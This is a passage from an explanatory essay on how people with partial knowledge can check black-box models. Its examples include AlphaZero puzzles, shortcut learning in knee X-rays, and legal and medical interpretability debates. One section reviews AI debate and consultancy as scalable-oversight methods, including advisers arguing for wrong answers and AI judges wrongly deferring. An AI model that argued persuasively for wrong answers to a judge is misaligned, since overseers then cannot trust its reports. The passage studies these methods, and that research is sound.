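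Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The table shows how many they solved.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

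Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But since scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain may still be real, but with only four players and 13 concepts, it could well be due to chance.

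The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. In the network experiments, they checked for general improvement by training some students on random AlphaZero positions, but the grandmasters had no such comparison group.

A puzzle counted as solved when the answer matched AlphaZero's, so the scores show only that the grandmasters came to agree with it more often. The evidence that AlphaZero was right comes from its playing strength and from analysis of the positions. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put his bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the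 queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. Changing this one feature of the position tests the chess idea as well as the model.

### X-rays that seemed to show who drinks beer

A surprising result can also have an ordinary explanation. In 2024, Brandon Hill and colleagues trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to perform deliberately absurd tasks, such as predicting whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

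The networks did better than chance. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives scores of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where guessing would score 0.5. Each score is the chance that the network ranks a random person who avoids the food or drink above a random person who does not, so it should not be read as an accuracy.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the researchers attribute the results to shortcuts, such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. In a separate study, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that a network could identify the clinical centre an X-ray came from more than 95% of the time.

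It does not take much for a site to give away what people eat. Imagine two equally large clinics, where 25% of patients avoid beans at one and 50% at the other. A network that recognises only the clinic will rank everyone from the second above everyone from the first. Two thirds of those who avoid beans go to the second clinic, compared with 40% of those who eat them, so its score is

$$\frac{1 + \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{2}{5}}{2} \approx 0.63$$

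These percentages are invented, but they show that a score like the one for beans requires no information about the knee.

Testing the network on patients from only one clinic would remove this shortcut, but others might remain. Hill says that when the team prevented a network from learning one of these patterns, it learned another that it had previously ignored. Networks could even predict the year of an X-ray. Some patterns could still hold at a new hospital. For example, if an X-ray reveals a patient's sex, and men drink more beer, the prediction could work in many places even if the knee contains no trace of beer.

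Explanations did not solve the problem either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) notes that the predictions about beans came with spurious heatmaps. If the network had predicted something more plausible, such as future fractures, equally well and for equally bad reasons, an expert might have taken a highlighted patch of bone for a discovery.

### Losing a discovery or excusing an error

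An expert who corrects every surprising behavior in a model will sometimes remove something valuable. Schut and colleagues describe a chess position in which most players would use a rook to press the attack on Black's king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage. If a grandmaster had marked this as a mistake and retrained the program, it would have become weaker, even though its explanations would have looked more sensible.

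The effect of a repair can help show whether it was justified. The developer keeps the original model, trains a second one without the disputed feature, and compares them on data from another site. If the feature was a local shortcut, removing it should reduce accuracy little at the other site and may improve it. If it was a real discovery, the repaired model should do worse at both sites. The developer can't distinguish the two cases by testing only at the original site, since removing a shortcut also lowers accuracy on data that contain it.

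The opposite mistake is to call an error a discovery. Hill says that the burden of proof "just goes way up" when researchers use models to find new patterns in medicine, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a test on data from another site passes 95% of real discoveries and 10% of shortcuts. If half of the surprising features are real, one that passes is real with probability

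$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.10} \approx 90\%$$

If only one in 50 is real, the same result gives a 16% chance that it is real. A second test with the same error rates would raise this to about 65%, but only if shortcuts that passed the first test were no more likely than others to pass the second. Testing at a third hospital may not meet that condition, because a shortcut shared by two hospitals is probably common elsewhere.

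Even a pattern that holds everywhere can be the wrong basis for a decision. One model predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma. That pattern was real, and it could hold at every hospital that gives those patients better care. But a doctor who relied on it to give asthma patients less care would remove the reason they had been doing well.

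## Deciding whether to use a black box where knowledge is limited

Experts who can test and repair a model still have to decide whether anyone should use it. The Article 6 experiments complicate this decision, because Steging and colleagues concede that the experts' tree would outperform the networks.

A black box seems most useful where the basis for its decisions is hardest to check. An office that knows all six conditions of the hospital benefit can test a network on each, but it could also write them into a short program and do without the network. An office that knows only three has a better reason to want a model that learns the rest from past decisions, but it cannot fully check whether the model has learned them.

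### Rules that experts know but cannot easily apply

This dilemma assumes that a program with the right rules can also get the facts, which is sometimes true. A black box would add nothing to the Dutch income tax service, for example, which Verheij (2020) praises in *Artificial intelligence as law*. The service's software applies explicit tax rules and fills in most of the form, because the government already has records of people's salaries, bank balances and mortgage payments.

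In court cases, by contrast, legal experts have to read each judgment and record the facts by hand before the Article 6 tree can use them, according to Steging and colleagues. Models that predict the verdict straight from the text avoid this work, but they are right only about 80% of the time. It may be better to use a black box to answer the tree's 32 factual questions, then use the tree to reach the verdict. An expert can then check each answer against the judgment. The black box has to be trained on labels for these answers, since a model that learns only from verdicts may mix up its concepts.

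The dilemma is also weaker for images. A dermatologist may recognise a melanoma without being able to write a rule that a computer could apply to the photograph. She can check the model's answers, but not all of its reasons.

In other cases, even a complete set of rules leaves the answer open. Verheij describes a 1967 case about a sign on a tower that read "The Netherlands disarm". The sign arguably broke a provincial landscape regulation, but the Dutch Supreme Court decided the regulation was not binding because it conflicted with freedom of speech. Every lawyer involved could have known both rules, but neither rule determines whether a sign on a tower counts as speech, and Verheij thinks nobody could really have predicted the outcome. Experts could not have written a program to settle that case or checked a model's reasons for settling it either way.

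Before buying a model, an office should find out whether it lacks the rule, the facts, or agreement about how the rule applies.

### The case for models that people can read

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that a separate explanation must sometimes misdescribe the black box, because an explanation that was always right would be a copy of the model. She recommends interpretable models, which people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules. She also disputes that these models are less accurate. On data with meaningful features, such as age and number of previous convictions, she finds that simple models often do as well as complex ones.

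*Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2025) takes the more common view that readable models tend to perform worse. The hospital benefit results support Rudin's view instead, since the rule-learning program with an expert's help did better than Bench-Capon's networks. But the benefit data is a table of facts, while chest X-rays are images, and nobody has a short list of rules that reads them as well as a neural network does.

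Readable models also solve only part of the problem. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use a framework with three gaps: between the user and the model, the model and reality, and the user and reality. A readable model narrows the first gap. The official would know for certain that the model requires four years of contributions, without relying on an explanation tool that could be wrong. But if the model left out the contributions rule, she could read every line without noticing, because she has never heard of the rule.

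### The case for explicit legal reasons

Bench-Capon, in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, argues that programs which decide legal cases should be built from lawyers' knowledge. One program he discusses predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy, but its only explanations were lists of frequent words. One list, for violations of Article 6, included "court", "January" and "September", which no lawyer could use to persuade a judge.

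Bench-Capon's deeper objection is that a legal decision has no independent "fact of the matter" against which to score it. A ruling succeeds if other lawyers accept its reasoning and it survives appeal. Past rulings are also an unreliable guide, because the law changes and many routine decisions are wrong. He cites experiments suggesting an error rate of more than 20% in routine decisions under a Dutch social assistance law, and points out that offices most want to automate decisions of this kind. A program with explicit rules greatly reduced the errors in British pension forecasts.

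He is happy to use machine learning for other legal work, such as searching thousands of documents for the relevant ones. A few irrelevant documents do little harm there, and a lawyer can check the results.

Bench-Capon wrote this before today's language models, which can produce a legal argument for almost any outcome. His complaint that many learned models offer no explanation is therefore out of date, but his demand for a good explanation still applies. An official can defend a sound argument in court even if the model reached its answer some other way, but she needs to know the law to tell whether the argument is sound.

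Explicit rules can fail too, as the biologists' perfectly readable rules for promoters did.

### The case for tested accuracy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) defends the use of black-box models in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They use both drugs because there is good evidence that they work. London argues that where causal knowledge is this poor, demanding an explanation can do harm, because a plausible but mistaken theory may displace a treatment or model that has passed its tests.

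Plausible medical theories have sometimes led to harmful treatments. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add that people can have good grounds for trusting a black box without seeing inside it, such as careful validation, robustness tests and a record of past successes. They also insist that a reliable output is not enough by itself to determine what a doctor should do.

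The disagreement with Bench-Capon depends largely on whether anyone can observe the right answer independently of the reasons for it. A patient recovers or does not, whatever the doctor believed. Watching a claimant afterwards would not show whether she was entitled to the hospital benefit. That depends on whether she met the conditions, so testing accuracy requires someone who knows them.

Even in medicine, accurate predictions are not enough, as the pneumonia model showed when it predicted low risk for asthma patients. London's argument is stronger for drugs, because doctors test a drug by giving it to people and seeing what happens. They would have to test the model the same way.

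### Trials, restrictions and abstention

In such a trial, researchers would randomly assign patients to doctors who use the model or doctors who do not, then compare the patients' outcomes. If the model led doctors to neglect people with asthma, a large enough trial could reveal this even if no one had suspected it. However, the result would be an average, which could mask harm to a small group. It would also apply only to patients, equipment and doctors like those in the trial.

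A trial would be harder to run in a benefits office, which has no outcome equivalent to a patient's recovery. Counting successful appeals would identify some wrongful refusals, but probably not wrongful awards, such as a pensioner's benefit paid to a thirty-year-old, because the recipients are unlikely to complain.

The office can instead restrict the model to decisions the office can check, or let the model abstain when it is unsure and pass the claim to an official. Abstention helps with blurred scans and borderline cases, but not when the model is missing a condition. If a model ignores age, it gives a ten-year-old the same output as a pensioner whose other details match, so it is equally confident about both. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies this arrangement for programs that grade other models' answers, accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest. It warns that confident errors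 are a reason not to let any automated judge make consequential decisions alone.

An official who knows some of the rules can do better by choosing which claims to handle herself. She can take over every claim where the model's reason falls outside her knowledge, regardless of the model's confidence.

### Debate before a judge who knows less

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Researchers hope each debater will expose the other's mistakes. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

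In early results, judges were right more often after debate than after consultancy when people did the arguing, but there was no clear difference when AI systems did. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy with one person. With AI systems in place of the people, they were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy.

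In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people and several language models as judges. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

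| Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41 | 58 |
| People, consultancy | 51 | 49 |
| People, debate, then a question on a related point | 51 | 58 |
| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 46 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85 | 79 |

The gains in the first and fourth rows are statistically significant, as is GPT-5.2's. The abstract presents this as support for using debate to help people oversee AI. That seems generous, because people still got 42% of the answers wrong after a debate, and random guessing would get 50% wrong. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so part of its gain may be a return to the average. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the gain in the third row could easily be due to chance.

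In groups of similar AI judges that discussed their answers, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, which is worrying for the official. In mixed groups, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were wrong.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps AI judges. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, the second model's criticism improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two.

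Criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two cases where it failed, judges checked far less after hearing from the critic and accepted its objection as evidence without verifying it. Further rounds of argument helped no more than a single criticism. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

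This suggests a modest use for debate in the benefits office. A second model could generate an objection such as "This claimant has only two years of contributions, and the regulations require four." The official should then look up the regulation rather than judge which argument sounds more convincing. If the regulation exists, she has learned a condition she can use in every later claim.

### Specialists who each know one field

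Sometimes the knowledge exists, but no single person has it all. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has, but can rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers and a specialist for each one. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" gives the right answer. A "no" rules out one wrong answer, chosen at random from the $K-1$ wrong ones. A model that answers correctly never gives the answer that the specialist has ruled out, while a model that answers wrongly gives it once in every $K-1$ times. If $r$ is the share of the model's answers that specialists rule out, its accuracy is

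$$A = 1 - (K-1)\,r$$

With five fields and 8% of answers ruled out, for example, the model's accuracy is $1 - 4 \times 0.08$, or 68%.

A "no" carries less information than the right answer, so the method needs $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many labels to get an equally precise estimate, where $K$ is the number of fields and $A$ is the accuracy. That is about five times as many with five fields and an accuracy of 70%, and about 65 times as many with 16 fields and an accuracy of 22%.

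Yin and colleagues tried this on medical abstracts sorted by disease type and on Japanese financial reports sorted into 16 industries. These are the estimated accuracies of the models in percent, with the average standard deviation of the estimate.

| Labels used | Medical abstracts | Financial reports |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 70.4 ± 1.0 | 21.7 ± 2.9 |
| Ruled-out answers only | 68.8 ± 1.1 | 26.6 ± 5.9 |
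| Both, weighted by precision | 69.7 ± 0.7 | 22.6 ± 2.6 |

Combining the two kinds of label gave the most precise estimates. The researchers also used the estimates to guide a program that designs AI workflows, and its workflows beat hand-designed ones on three sets of questions.

Instead of asking specialists, Yin and colleagues generated the "no" answers from the known right ones, so the answers contained no mistakes. Real mistakes could matter a lot, because the formula multiplies them. With 16 industries, an error of one percentage point in $r$ shifts the estimated accuracy by 15 percentage points.

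The method also measures accuracy, which is the wrong measure if a model can be 99% accurate while ignoring two conditions. It fills in missing answers without supplying the reasons for them. A benefits office could learn more from its specialists by asking each of them why an answer is wrong.

### What European law requires

In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell them how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the two interests.

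The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that does not describe the decision. The official's habit of changing one fact and resubmitting the claim also produces the kind of information the court had in mind.

That ruling concerns fully automated decisions. The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including those public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and override them. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed this duty. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that control access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

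Article 86 gives people the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. The right applies even if an official made the final decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* says the right starts on 2 August 2026. That date appears to stand, because the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the article that defines high-risk systems is in the postponed part, which leaves some doubt about whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

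### An office that knows three of six conditions

The hospital benefit is British, so EU law would not govern it. Suppose instead that an office in an EU country runs a similar benefit. It knows the conditions about marriage, capital and presence in the country, but not those about age, contributions and distance. A supplier offers it a network that agrees with 99% of past decisions. The network applies four conditions perfectly but ignores age and distance, two of the conditions the office does not know.

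The office has 1,200 claims to decide. Suppose that 600 are good and that 100 fail on each of the six conditions alone.

| Claims | Number | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fail a condition that the office knows | 300 | Refuse them by explicit rule |
| Pass those conditions, but the network would refuse | 100 | Hold them and investigate the reason |
| Pass those conditions, and the network would award | 800 | Have specialists check a random sample before paying |

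The office does not need the network for the first 300 claims, because three lines of code can refuse them and the office can give the reason in each letter. The network is useful only for the other 900 claims, where the office cannot check the reasons for the network's decisions, so the office faces the same dilemma on a small scale.

It should still test the network by breaking the three known conditions in approved claims. The network will pass, but the coverage calculation showed that passing tests on half of the possible faults gives only moderate reassurance.

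The network would refuse the next 100 claims because of contributions. The office should not send those refusals yet, since it could not defend them. It can change the contributions in some approved claims to confirm that the network uses them, then find out whether contributions should affect the decision. The network can only have learned this rule if earlier officials applied it, so a retired colleague or an old training manual may give the answer fastest.

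The 800 proposed awards are the most dangerous group, because 200 of them are wrong. The office could ask specialists in pensions, social insurance and hospital travel to check 50 of them, each looking only for breaches of the rules in their own field. They should find about a dozen bad awards, and there is only about a 0.1% chance that none of the 50 breaches the age rule.

That sample is large enough only because this group contains so many near misses. On claims generated by Bench-Capon's original method, a network that ignores age makes about six mistakes in 1,200 awards. With a sample of 50, the office would then miss the fault 78% of the time, and it would need about 600 claims for a 95% chance of catching it. Mistakes this rare cost little at first, but they could become expensive if people under pensionable age learned that the office was paying them.

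If no specialists are available, the choice is harder. Officials who know only three conditions would pay all 900 remaining claimants, 300 of them wrongly, while the faulty network would wrongly pay 200. The network would be better than the officials, which is London's point. But the office would not know this, because it could not count the mistakes of either without someone who knows the other conditions. It should use the network only to pick out claims for further investigation, where a mistake wastes some of an official's time, and keep looking for someone who knows the rules.

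If the specialists can state the conditions behind their objections, the office will eventually have all six conditions. It can then write them into its program and stop using the network to decide claims.
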